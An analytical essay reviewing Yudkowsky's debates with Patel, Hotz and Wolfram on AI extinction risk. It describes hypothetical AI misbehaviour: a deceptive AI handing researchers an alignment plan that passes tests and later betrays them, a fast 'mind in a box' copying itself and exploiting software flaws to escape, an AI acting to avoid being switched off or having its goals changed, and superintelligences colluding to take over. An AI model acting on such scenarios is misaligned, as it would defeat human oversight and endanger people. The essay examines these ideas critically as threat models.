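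Then Patel admitted that he would take the offer for his own children. Yudkowsky said that in that case they were arguing about imaginary other people, whom Patel could make as stubborn as he liked.

Yudkowsky answered one part of the objection convincingly. The jar shows that people don't value copies of their genes for their own sake, and Patel's admission shows that at least one person would give them up for something better. But Patel had asked about results as well as motives. An AI company might be content with a system that doesn't share its goal but reliably does what the company wants, just as people have mostly kept passing on their genes without valuing them for their own sake. Yudkowsky answered that people will stop once they have better options, which nobody can check yet. He would have made a stronger case with birth rates than with an imaginary company, since birth rates in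 most rich countries have already fallen below the level that keeps the population steady.

Patel recommended that impatient listeners skip to one stretch of the interview. Dwarkesh Podcast's chapter list divides that stretch into 27 minutes on whether alignment could be easier than we think and nearly 42 on what AIs will want. Both questions also come up in the first half-hour, so a listener who skips ahead hears the longest argument about them but misses the earlier discussion of the actress, the alien religion and the replacement DNA. Another chapter, on Yudkowsky's record, is titled "Predictions (or lack thereof)", so Patel evidently wasn't satisfied on that subject.

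The question underlying these disputes was how sure anyone can be about something nobody understands. Patel thought that confusion about what happens inside these systems should make Yudkowsky less certain of doom. Yudkowsky answered that someone without a detailed model has to choose which set of possibilities to be ignorant about, a reply one listener particularly liked. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make the chance of winning 50%, because the ignorance should be spread over all the possible numbers, and only one of them wins.

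This explains well why "we don't know" needn't mean even odds, but not which set of possibilities we should use in this case. Survival looks very unlikely if we spread our uncertainty over every goal a mind could have, but the odds could be much better if we spread it over only the goals that training on human text tends to produce. Patel's first objection was in effect an argument for using the second set, so it remains unanswered.

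### Patel's second objection: let AIs do the work

Adams had asked on Bankless whether an AI just short of superintelligence could tell us how to solve alignment, but he moved on after Yudkowsky answered. Patel spent 23 minutes on the subject. He argued that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field, so people could have AIs propose ways of aligning a superintelligence and keep the ones that work.

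Yudkowsky replied with a scenario in which an AI hands over a plan, along with predictions of how the next system will behave while it's still too weak to hurt anyone. All the predictions come true. The researchers then make the system more powerful, and for the first time their lives depend on the part of the plan they couldn't test, so if the plan was a trick, they find out only when it kills them.

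His second point was that effective altruists had spent ten years trying to decide whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Both are human, and he thought both were honest, yet people still couldn't tell who was right. He thought they would do worse at judging advice from something alien that might be lying.

Patel answered the second point sensibly. Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly disagree about forecasts, and Patel thought it would be much easier to choose between them if each wrote down an actual method in something close to computer code. Yudkowsky said judging the methods that way would be harder than finding security flaws by reading an operating system's code, because the code wouldn't show what happens as an AI grows dangerously smart.

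Patel said that alignment techniques seemed to carry over from one generation of models to the next, so success with weaker systems should be some evidence about stronger ones. Yudkowsky replied that the techniques hadn't really worked on the earlier models and failed more visibly on the later ones.

Yudkowsky had a strong answer on whether people could check an AI's work on safety, and Patel didn't overcome it. A bridge can fail a load test without killing the engineer, and the test resembles real use. With AI, the important difference between the test and real use is whether the system could get away with betrayal. But Patel's objection also applies to partial help. AIs might find bugs in experiments or make it easier to see what goes on inside a network, and people can check much of this work piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Patel left open whether enough of it would add up to safety in time.

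Yudkowsky discussed the same subject with Fridman, but his answer there persuaded fewer people. Listeners reported him as saying that an AI trained on people's approval will learn to give answers they approve of, which aren't necessarily true. One listener replied that sometimes only a true answer gets approval. If an AI says the cube root of 148,877 is 53, for example, you can check by multiplying 53 × 53 × 53. The listener also imagined the Wright brothers asking an AI how wings work and getting half the explanation. They would have built something, found it didn't behave as expected, and come back for the other half.

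Another listener called Yudkowsky's position contradictory because he believes people could solve alignment given enough time, which implies they could recognise a solution, but also says they couldn't check one that came from an AI. A third listener explained the difference. People working slowly with one another don't have to deal with a deceptive partner, but people in a hurry with an AI might. Yudkowsky's first point to Patel also answers the Wright brothers example, since the brothers could crash and try again. People who heard only the Fridman interview had to work this out for themselves.

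Patel asked what the plan would be if governments did stop AI, and Yudkowsky's answer was to enhance human intelligence. He listed some long shots, such as training people with brain scanners to notice when they are rationalising, or scanning a brain and running a faster copy on a computer. One listener gathered that Yudkowsky had more faith in this than in having AI "do our alignment homework", but still asked whether Yudkowsky meant higher productivity, new drugs or something else. Yudkowsky had gone through the examples so quickly that even an interested listener remembered only the general idea.

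### The mind in the box

Yudkowsky tried to explain to Fridman what it would be like to face something much smarter than us, using a thought experiment he said he had been working on. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box connected to an alien civilisation's internet. In the scenario, Fridman thinks far faster than the aliens who built the box and wants to change something about their world.

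The thought experiment depends mostly on speed. If Fridman thought ten thousand times faster than the aliens, he would wait about a week for them to finish a one-minute reply. He could read everything they had published, look for flaws in their software and copy himself onto other machines before anyone noticed he was doing anything. Yudkowsky wanted him to think this through and see that an AI would be in the same position relative to humans.

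Fridman kept stopping to think about persuading the aliens and whether he would want to harm them, while Yudkowsky kept steering him back to how he would get out. Listeners found the exchange uncomfortable. One said that many people freeze when they have to be inventive on the spot, and suggested giving Fridman a few options to choose from. Another thought Fridman couldn't see where the exercise was going, and admitted to boring people in the same way when they couldn't see the point. A third complained that whenever Yudkowsky got close to an important idea, Fridman changed the subject and Yudkowsky had to start building up to a new one.

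These explanations are all plausible, but the thought experiment is also flawed because it requires a decent person to imagine himself as the dangerous party. Fridman could easily imagine being fast and trapped, but had more trouble imagining why he would do something terrible to the aliens, because he wouldn't. The story shows that a fast mind could take over, but it provides no motive for killing everyone.

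A newcomer to LessWrong, who had read only a little of Yudkowsky's work, thought the story was an excellent way to imagine a large difference in intelligence, much better than trying to picture someone several times cleverer than John von Neumann. But the newcomer pointed out that it puts a human among aliens, and so assumes that AI and humanity are alien to each other. The newcomer proposed putting a sped-up von Neumann in a box in a world of slower humans instead. Even an army of such von Neumanns probably wouldn't kill everyone, the newcomer thought, because they would see us as their own kind, though they might fight us over something like factory farming.

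Fridman had suggested the same thing when he said that the data behind these models is deeply human. Yudkowsky called the data a shadow of humanity. He said that an alien who studied it would learn a lot about what people are like inside, but that a mind gradient descent finds by training on it needn't be human.

The newcomer wasn't convinced, and compared training to finding the highest point of a function. The search method shouldn't matter much, since every method should arrive at the same place, so an AI that learns from human material should end up like a human even though gradient descent works differently from evolution. Another reader pointed out that these methods generally find a *local* peak. If a landscape has several hills of similar height, where you end up depends on where you start, so two systems could do equally well on the same data and have very different minds. That answers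 the newcomer's comparison, but it doesn't show that any of those other minds would be dangerous.

Someone else asked why a mind in a box would be in a hurry. People are impatient because they die, but a program could wait. The usual answer, from instrumental convergence, is that its makers might switch it off or change its goals while it waits. One listener had missed that idea in the interview.

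The thought experiment got an idea across to someone new to the subject, who could afterwards explain what it showed, what assumption it relied on and how to test that assumption. Fridman hadn't managed to do this during the conversation.

### How listeners judged the explanations

The critic on The Motte advised Yudkowsky to prepare an explanation of about five minutes, without any jargon that an ordinary member of Congress wouldn't know, and to practise it on people who have never programmed a computer or read the Sequences. The host could then raise objections for Yudkowsky to rebut. The critic thought Yudkowsky had rebutted objections "to great effect" with Patel, who knew much more than Roberts and asked better questions.

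Yudkowsky's 49-second answer to Patel suggests he had no trouble being brief. He could have used the other four minutes to explain what training does, why the resulting goals might be wrong, and why even harmless goals lead to conflict. A few listeners would still have objected to the first step, but they would have known what it was.

Another participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* thought Yudkowsky *can* make a tight argument but leaves out the details that would let anyone test it. This person also suspected, without offering evidence, that Yudkowsky was after donations. Someone else, who loves EconTalk, had skipped the episode because they were tired of predictions of doom, so even a clear explanation early in the interview would not have reached them.

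The LessWrong post *econtalk podcast eliezer yudkowsky on the dangers of ai* was more favourable. Its author, who had read the Sequences, considered the EconTalk interview one of Yudkowsky's better recent ones, but described the reaction of the show's usual audience as "mixed at best". Many commenters hadn't read the Sequences, and the author doubted that an hour was enough to make up for that. The author suggested a series like *WIRED* magazine's, in which an expert explains a subject at five levels of difficulty.

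The Patel interview got the most praise for clarity of the three, though not from everyone. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum called it the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen. They had learned his views more efficiently from it than from his essays, and found it easier to follow, though still not very easy. They thought he had done relatively well but needed help with public relations, because the public and policymakers have different assumptions from his usual readers. They also wanted him to face better-informed opponents than Patel, and suggested the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun.

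The LessWrong reader who wanted a paper with references searched the Patel transcript for new arguments but gave up, frustrated that spoken sentences often aren't even grammatical. The reader wanted definitions and claims that others could cite and attack, and suggested paying someone to write them up. The four-hour conversation gave the poster a sense of how Yudkowsky thinks, but someone who wanted to check his premises had to find them in exchanges about Buffy and jars of DNA.

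Understanding the case didn't guarantee agreement, either. According to *econtalk podcast eliezer yudkowsky on the dangers of ai*, some EconTalk commenters said they had read the Sequences but weren't persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments.

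## What was settled in the debate with George Hotz?

Yudkowsky and George Hotz settled very little in their debate on 15 August 2023, which lasted about ninety minutes. They agreed on some preliminaries and found one clear disagreement, about whether superintelligent AIs could trust each other. But neither showed that people's survival depends on the answer.

Hotz is a programmer who became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. In June 2023 he made his third appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman introduced him as the founder of comma.ai, a self-driving company, and of a newer firm, according to the transcript in Podchaser's *#387* (2023). The newer firm builds computers for running AI, so Hotz had a commercial interest in the subject.

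Dwarkesh Patel moderated the debate, which was streamed live on Twitter and YouTube. According to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), he promised at the start to "mostly stay out of the way", and he did, apart from a few follow-up questions. The same page shows about 202,000 views, far fewer than for the Fridman interview, though neither count is dated.

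Hotz began by conceding more than most of Yudkowsky's critics do. He accepted the orthogonality thesis and agreed that an AI could improve itself. But he denied that an AI in a server farm could suddenly become vastly more intelligent and kill everyone with diamond nanobots, and said that such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that his argument required only a large enough gap between AI and people, however long it took to open, and asked Hotz how large a gap would be fatal. They spent much of the next hour and a half repeating this exchange in different forms.

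### Does it matter when superintelligence arrives?

Hotz kept returning to timing. He said people need to know when to shut an AI down, and that politicians will reasonably ask whether superintelligence is one year, ten years or a thousand years away before they act. Yudkowsky said it's much harder to predict when something will happen than where things will end up. He expected AGI within their lifetimes but wouldn't be more exact, and he said that just before it arrived, nobody would know it was imminent.

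Hotz was confident that there would be no superintelligence within ten years. When Yudkowsky asked how he knew, he cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for a decade. This was a poor example, because driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer who was already worried about AI agreed with Hotz that timing is important, but complained that he treated not knowing when superintelligence will arrive as evidence that it is decades away.

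Hotz gave a better argument the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hotz, 2023). He estimated that all the world's computers can do about 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations a second) and all the world's brains about 160,000, which is 80,000 times as much, or a little over 16 doublings. He also estimated that the world produces about 0.5 zettaflops of new computing power a year, a quarter of the existing stock, and so assumed that the stock doubles every four years. On these figures, the computing power of machines would match that of human brains in about 65 years.

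The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If computing power grows 25% a year, compounded, it doubles in just over three years and the wait falls to about 50 years. If it doubles every year, the wait is 16 years. Hotz also expected an economy run by machines to double about every two years, compared with about 23 years today, and said this sounds awesome rather than like doom.

Yudkowsky had already agreed during the debate that human brains have far more computing power in total than machines do. He thought the comparison was misleading because people are bad at combining their brainpower. Hotz disagreed and said that companies and governments are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky replied that you can often point out their mistakes, which you couldn't do with a real superintelligence.

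Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat an online team of some 50,000 people who voted on each move. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no number of people, with any amount of practice, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. He is surely right about chess, where 50,000 weak players together can't match one very strong one. But many other tasks are easier to divide. A company can design an airliner that no single engineer could, so adding up human brainpower is more meaningful than the chess example suggests.

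Hotz cared about timing mainly because more time would let people solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on the problem and they weren't going to solve it. This was his weakest answer on timing, since on Bankless he had said that people would solve alignment if they had fifty years and unlimited retries. By his own account, then, extra decades would help, at least if researchers could also learn from failures that don't kill everyone. A slow rise in AI capabilities might provide some of those failures, because weaker systems would go wrong first. Yudkowsky could still argue that the lessons wouldn't carry over to systems strong enough to take control, but he would need to make that argument rather than rely on his opinion of the researchers.

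### "We agree there's no foom"

Hotz came prepared to argue against foom, expecting Yudkowsky to defend it. But when Hotz asked about AIs that rewrite their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer talked about that because people find it hard to believe and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Hotz took this as agreement that there would be no foom. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that he still expected something of the kind but didn't think it was a crux. Hotz announced the agreement several more times, including in his closing remarks, where Yudkowsky corrected him again. Hotz should have listened to the corrections, but Yudkowsky had made the mistake easy by declining to defend a claim he still believed, since listeners often take that to mean the speaker has given it up.

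They also had different ideas of how the argument for doom fits together. Like Hanson, Hotz treated it as a chain in which every step has to hold. Suppose it has five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The probability of doom is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and it falls to zero if Hotz disproves any one step. On this view, refuting foom or nanobots is enough to win.

Yudkowsky thought there were many routes to human extinction. An AI might improve itself in a month and seize power, companies might hand over control bit by bit for thirty years, or several AIs might fight a war that killed people as bystanders. If there were three independent routes, each with a 0.5 probability of leading to extinction, the probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. If Hotz ruled out one route, it would fall only to 0.75. On this view, Hotz could win the argument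 about rapid self-improvement and still have good reason to worry.

Neither picture is quite right, because the routes share some steps. All three examples need AIs that are much more capable than people and don't care enough about keeping people alive. If the probability of that is 0.5, and the other figures apply only when it's true, the total is 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.44. Disproving the shared step would defeat the whole argument, while a case against foom would remove only one route. Hotz spent most of his time on speed and nanobots, which are parts of particular routes, and had already conceded orthogonality, which is part of the case for the shared step.

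Yudkowsky summed up his view by comparing plans for living among superintelligences to perpetual motion machines. An inventor can keep adding gears until he can't see why the machine won't run. A physicist doesn't have to find the flaw in each design, because no arrangement of gears creates energy. Likewise, Yudkowsky said, if none of the superintelligences wants people to live happily ever after, no clever arrangement of them will make that happen.

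Yudkowsky's comparison with the conservation of energy explains why he wasn't much interested in Hotz's details. But nobody has tested the rule that people do well only if some powerful agent wants them to, whereas physicists have tested the conservation of energy very thoroughly. Hanson's example of retired people, whom property laws protect, is just the kind of arrangement Yudkowsky was ruling out. Yudkowsky was also assuming that none of the AIs will care about people, which is the shared step. One viewer who discussed the debate on LessWrong found that assumption far from obvious, and wondered why Yudkowsky, who is good at explaining things, didn't explain it better.

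### Why would an AI start with us?

Hotz asked whether people would be dead if aliens arrived. He expected an easy yes, but Yudkowsky said it depended on the aliens, and that he might give unknown aliens a five per cent chance of being nice. Both men agreed that any aliens able to get here would also be able to kill everyone.

A viewer pointed out that this was an odd figure for someone so sure that AI will kill everyone, since aliens would come from a long competition with other species, whereas engineers can at least partly shape an AI and look inside it. Another viewer answered that aliens, unlike AI, would have evolved as we did, so they might share a few of our values. This is a new form of the dispute between Pope and Yudkowsky about human data, and Hotz didn't pursue it.

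Hotz argued that people would be a poor target because they would fight back with help from other AIs, and an AI that wanted atoms could get them more easily from Jupiter. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would deal with people first because they can build another superintelligence. This is a much better reason to target people than wanting their atoms, since Jupiter has more matter than Earth.

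Hotz's answer about other AIs deserved more attention than it got. Yudkowsky said that if people are like planets, some AIs will be moons that help them, but others will be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. The Sun has more than 99% of the solar system's mass, but whether AIs will differ by anything like as much depends on how quickly they improve. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, the defenders will have AIs nearly as strong as the attacker's, along with most of the factories and power stations. One viewer asked why people couldn't use the weaker AIs they had already built to defend their chip factories. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that those AIs wouldn't be on our side either, but this makes speed more relevant than he allowed, because if progress is slow, he has to show that almost all the AIs will be misaligned, not only the first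 very powerful one.

Patel asked why, even if the AIs started by building Dyson spheres (vast shells of solar collectors around a star), they wouldn't come for people afterwards. Hotz said this would happen slowly, so it would be a problem for future generations. By one viewer's account, he expected the AIs to take about a thousand years to use up the rest of the solar system.

Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that, and a rough calculation supports him. Everything people have built weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms, while the Moon, Mars, Mercury, the asteroids and Jupiter's moons together weigh about 1.4 × 10²⁴. Growing from the first figure to the second takes about thirty doublings, or sixty years if each doubling takes two years, the rate that Hotz called awesome. Even at today's doubling time of about 23 years, it would take only about 700 years. Lifting material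 off planets and removing the heat would slow this down, but Hotz can't expect growth that fast and also count on a thousand quiet years.

Hotz does fear one disaster, which is that AIs will give people everything they ever wanted. Yudkowsky was briefly speechless when Hotz said this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from earlier that summer, Hotz similarly names "wire heading", in which people end up amusing themselves to death, as the most obvious way for humanity to end.

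### Could AIs trust each other?

Hotz asked why a war would be between humans and machines, when humans mostly fight other humans. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents don't waste resources fighting each other if they can make a deal. He expected superintelligences to make such a deal and to exclude humans because humans would have nothing to offer.

They argued about this in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two AIs each control half the world's data centres. Each can cooperate by leaving the other alone or defect by attacking, and they choose at the same moment without a second chance. The points show what each outcome is worth to the first AI:

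| | The other AI cooperates | The other AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| First AI cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First AI defects | 5 | 1 |

Each AI does better by defecting, since it gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Hotz wrote the day after the debate that he was "99% sure" that reliable cooperation is impossible for complex systems in the real world with limited time. Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would have a strong motive to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to do it. He didn't describe a method, although he had co-written a paper about one.

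In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and four colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One of these programs, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate.

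Two copies of FairBot cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. The theorem says that if you can prove that *a proof of some statement would make the statement true*, you can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

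This works without any trust or repeated contact, but the original result applied to idealised programs with unlimited time to look for proofs. Andrew Critch later showed that programs with limited time can do it too, if the limit is high enough.

Hotz knew about the research and gave two reasons why it wouldn't help. He said the problem isn't solvable for programs in general, which is correct, because no program can work out what every other program will do. He also expects AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can read, including other AIs, and he thinks this is his real disagreement with Yudkowsky. He added that showing his source code to someone he was negotiating with is "the last thing I want to do", because as a hacker he knows what people can do with it.

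Several viewers pointed out a way round both objections. Each AI could write a short, simple program to negotiate for it, and the two programs could read each other's code and make the deal, so the AIs wouldn't have to read each other. Similarly, two companies can sign a contract without understanding how the other works internally.

But this leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is how the AIs can verify what program each is running and make each other stick to the result. An AI could send an honest negotiator and then ignore the deal, or show its rival one program and run another. A phone already does a little of this verification, with a separate chip that keeps secret keys even from the phone's operating system and can attest to its software. Two hostile AIs could use such a chip only if both trusted whoever made it.

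Another viewer suggested that the AIs design a neutral referee together and check that nobody had tampered with it. For example, they could build ten copies, let the more suspicious AI choose nine to take apart, and switch on the tenth. A single doctored copy would then escape detection only one time in ten. So verification isn't obviously impossible, but nobody in the discussion could point to a working system that mutually hostile programs could rely on. One viewer recalled that a program that played at random won a small tournament in 2013 whose entrants included some relatives of FairBot.

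Hotz therefore had the stronger case that no one knows how to do this, but he was too confident that it can't be done at all. The one-shot game is also the hardest version of the problem, because players who expect to meet again can punish a betrayal, and AIs that share a planet would probably meet very often.

Hotz's larger mistake was to think that the AIs' failure to cooperate would save us. Near the end, Patel asked him why people would be safe even if the AIs never cooperated. Hotz answered, roughly, that nature still exists although humans dominate the planet. He pictured the AIs fighting each other indefinitely while humans fought other humans, and seemed content with that. But a village between two armies isn't safe just because the armies hate each other. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the viewer made the same point, that AIs aren't any friendlier to humans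 just because they can't cooperate with each other. Someone else doubted that people could play the AIs off against each other, because the least intelligent player is more likely to be the one who gets used.

Yudkowsky didn't need his claim that AIs would unite against people, either. If AIs with no concern for people took over, it would hardly matter whether they had made an agreement with each other first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of Yudkowsky's worries, thought the claim was hard to believe and that Yudkowsky could have left it out.

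### Nanobots

An hour into the debate, Hotz asked how exactly everyone would die, and whether it would involve diamond nanobots. Yudkowsky said he might lose some listeners if he talked about nanobots. He said they could ignore nanobots, since a superintelligence wouldn't need them to kill everyone, but added that of course it would really use them. At some point he held up Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which he had recommended to the Bankless audience.

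Hotz said that designing nanobots is a very hard search problem. Yudkowsky kept asking why, and Hotz kept answering that you just can't do it. Hotz explained himself better the next day. Everyone accepts that a superintelligence couldn't break AES, a standard encryption method, because there are too many possible keys to try. Hotz thinks we should accept that many other searches are just as hopeless, including building working nanobots at the first attempt.

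AES is a misleading example, though, because its designers built it so that you learn nothing about the right key from a wrong guess. Even if 127 of the 128 digits in a binary key are correct, the message still comes out as nonsense. Problems in nature usually aren't like that. A protein could fold into an astronomical number of shapes, but the AI program AlphaFold learned to predict the right one for many proteins without trying them all.

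Hotz had brought up AlphaFold because it learned from existing data instead of working everything out from physics. Yudkowsky replied that it had needed only the existing data, and no new experiments. Both descriptions are accurate. Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins before AlphaFold could learn from them. Nobody has measured a diamond nanobot, so an AI would have to rely on physics or do the experiments to build one. AlphaFold shows that a huge search space needn't be a barrier, but not that the data needed to build nanobots would be available.

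When Hotz called self-replicating machines a pipe dream, Yudkowsky cited bacteria as a counterexample. Hotz was surprised to hear that a superintelligence might build things out of something other than silicon, and said this wasn't the usual story about foom. Bacteria prove that tiny machines can copy themselves using ordinary materials, but not that anyone could make a diamond version or one that kills everybody at once.

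Hotz also pointed out that Covid hadn't come close to killing everyone and that a biological weapon would struggle to do so. Yudkowsky preferred not to discuss how to kill people, but he agreed that a disease alone would be unlikely to kill literally everyone. Hotz said that humanity had been through worse and would be fine. Yudkowsky asked whether it had ever fought off waves of alien invaders, and Hotz protested that this was unfair. The question was fair enough, because having survived plagues is little evidence that people would survive an opponent who can watch what they do and respond.

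### How efficient is the brain?

About 73 minutes in, Hotz asked how close the brain is to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a computer to use when it erases one bit of information. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about a million times more than the limit. Hotz thought the brain might already be almost at the limit because evolution has strongly favoured efficiency, but Yudkowsky found this biologically implausible. In his post, Hotz put today's chips between 10 and 10,000 times above the limit.

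Hotz wanted to show that machines can't get enormously better at thinking than people. If the brain already does nearly as much thinking as physics permits with the energy it uses, an AI that does a thousand times more thinking will need close to a thousand times more power.

The calculation is short. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature it comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, and Hotz's estimate in the debate was that it performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. So each operation uses

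20 / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules,

which is about 670,000 times the limit. That is nearly six orders of magnitude, as Yudkowsky said.

However, the limit applies to each bit, and a single operation may erase many bits. If each erases a hundred, the brain is only about 6,700 times above the limit, or nearly four orders of magnitude. For the brain to be within a factor of ten of the limit, each operation would have to erase around 67,000 bits, which seems far too many for something as simple as one brain cell passing on a signal. The number of operations is also a guess. One viewer thought 10¹⁶ was ten or a hundred times too high, which would put the brain even further from the limit. Yudkowsky was therefore probably closer than Hotz, although both relied on a rough estimate of what the brain does.

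The answer doesn't affect the debate much. A brain has to run on 20 watts because a body has to feed it, but a data centre can draw 100 megawatts, as much power as five million brains. Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, an AI in that data centre could do the thinking of five million people, without the delay of talking to one another. The limit also restricts energy, not speed. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer travel more than a million times faster.

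### What viewers made of it

Most of the detailed verdicts come from people who already took the danger seriously, many of them on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Mowshowitz thought the debate went quite well for the first half or so, then got steadily worse as Hotz raised subjects he hadn't had time to think through, especially the prisoner's dilemma. He noticed that Hotz usually changed the subject after Yudkowsky gave his standard reply, and he wished Hotz had pressed Yudkowsky when the reply wasn't fully convincing. He also thought the case didn't depend on most of the points that Hotz treated as essential to it. He described Yudkowsky as defending a fixed position and Hotz as a challenger who chose the topics, an arrangement that other viewers disliked.

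In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023), Daniel Miessler, who writes about computer security, decided that Hotz had lost, mainly because it was so hard to tell what he was arguing. Miessler eventually worked out two claims. The first was that AI will develop slowly enough for people to prepare, which he rejected because the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken only a few years. The second was that AIs have no reason to form goals that conflict with ours. He thought Yudkowsky had completely refuted this by saying that goals help any system that is getting better at solving problems. Yudkowsky's point is a reason to expect AIs to have goals, but it doesn't show that the goals will be hostile.

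Miessler found Yudkowsky's case compelling and frightening, but he thought Hotz had missed the best reply, which is that taking over the world, like anything else, is very hard to do well the first time. He imagined a criminal telling an AI agent to hire a swarm of drones and kill someone in public, after which governments would rush through new laws. This contradicts Yudkowsky's prediction on Bankless that AI will kill everyone before it has killed a million people. Miessler hoped for early failures that would frighten people but be small enough to survive. He also wanted future debaters to settle one disagreement at a time.

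*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* is critical of both men. The viewer who wrote it thought Hotz had gone from saying things could turn out well to saying they definitely would, and had assumed without evidence that AIs would be like people. The viewer also thought Yudkowsky hadn't argued with much skill and had passed over foom too quickly, since he and Hotz plainly disagreed about it. The debate changed none of the viewer's own views about the danger, and the viewer didn't expect that it had changed many of Hotz's.

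At least one viewer, who had expected AGI within one to three years, agreed with Hotz by the end and changed their estimate to something nearer ten years. They said a point made after the first hour had persuaded them, but didn't say which one.

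## Did four hours with Stephen Wolfram get further?

Yudkowsky got further with Stephen Wolfram than he had with Hotz, but it took most of four hours. By the end they were discussing whether an AI that picks up a goal nobody intended would usually kill people. The case for a high probability of doom depends on the answer being yes. They didn't agree on the answer, and Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his calculations.

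Walker's *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm* introduces Wolfram as a physicist, computer scientist and businessman who founded Wolfram Research and created the mathematical software Mathematica. Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* argues that very simple rules can produce enormously complicated behaviour. He has a commercial interest in AI because his company sells a programming language that he recommends as a tool for language models. According to The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*, he sees AI mainly as a further stage of automation.

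Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) was closer to a joint inquiry than a debate. Wolfram had no rival theory of the future to defend, and he spent much of the time asking Yudkowsky what he meant. Yudkowsky objects even to the term "AI risk". He says nobody would call an asteroid heading straight for Earth "asteroid risk", a line MIRI (2025) quoted when it announced the episode. His comparison depends on someone having already worked out the asteroid's course, and Wolfram doubts that anyone can do that for AI.

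### What is computational irreducibility?

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit to predict where it will be in ten years, without tracking it until then. Pollack, in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, gives two bodies moving under each other's gravity as an example of a system with this kind of shortcut. Wolfram calls a system without one computationally irreducible. He said in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* that to find out what such a system will do, "you have to explicitly run the rules".

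His favourite examples are cellular automata, in which a row of black and white squares determines the row below it. Suppose the first row has a single black square, and a new square is black if the square directly above it or either of that square's neighbours is black. The black stretch grows by one square on each side at every step, so after *n* steps it is 2*n* + 1 squares wide. We can therefore calculate that it will be 2,000,001 squares wide after a million steps without drawing all the rows.

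A rule called Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A new square is black if the square above and to its left is black, or if at least one of the other two above it is, but not if both of these are true. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

The squares down the middle go black, black, white, black, black, black, and then show no pattern that anyone has found. Nobody knows a formula for the middle square of the millionth row, so computers find it by working through the rows before it. Nobody has proved whether a real shortcut exists, even for this example, which is Wolfram's best known. He has offered prize money to anyone who can settle the question.

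But Rule 30 also has features that anyone can predict. The squares at the two ends are always black, so after a million steps the pattern is 2,000,001 squares wide, however irregular the inside looks. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of reducibility."

He applied the idea to AI well before he met Yudkowsky. Wolfram (2023) warned in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that any attempt to predict how AI will develop runs into irreducibility. A neural network repeats simple arithmetic billions of times, and an engineer who knows every number inside it may still have to run it to see what it does.

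### Consciousness, ethics and the speed of thought

About 23 minutes in, the conversation turned to consciousness. For nearly an hour, the two men discussed consciousness, ethics, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics. *Theories with mentalistic atoms are as validly called ...*, a LessWrong post by a listener who disagrees with Wolfram, quotes several of these exchanges.

In one, Wolfram says he has never believed in a single index of intelligence, since he is good at some things and knows he is "pretty dumb" at others. That is sensible about people, but Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single index. If one athlete beats you in all ten events of the decathlon, you don't need to agree on a scoring system to know who won. The objection is stronger against forecasts about the years before superintelligence, when an AI may be far ahead of people at some tasks and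 behind at others.

Wolfram also asked how Yudkowsky would feel about a man whose mind moved gradually into a computer as his brain failed. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets a little darker whenever someone dies, even though the atoms continue as before. "Viscerally, I agree with you," Wolfram answered, but he said he had trouble agreeing scientifically. He thinks ethics describes how humans feel, and he could imagine people who would put the planet ahead of the human race.

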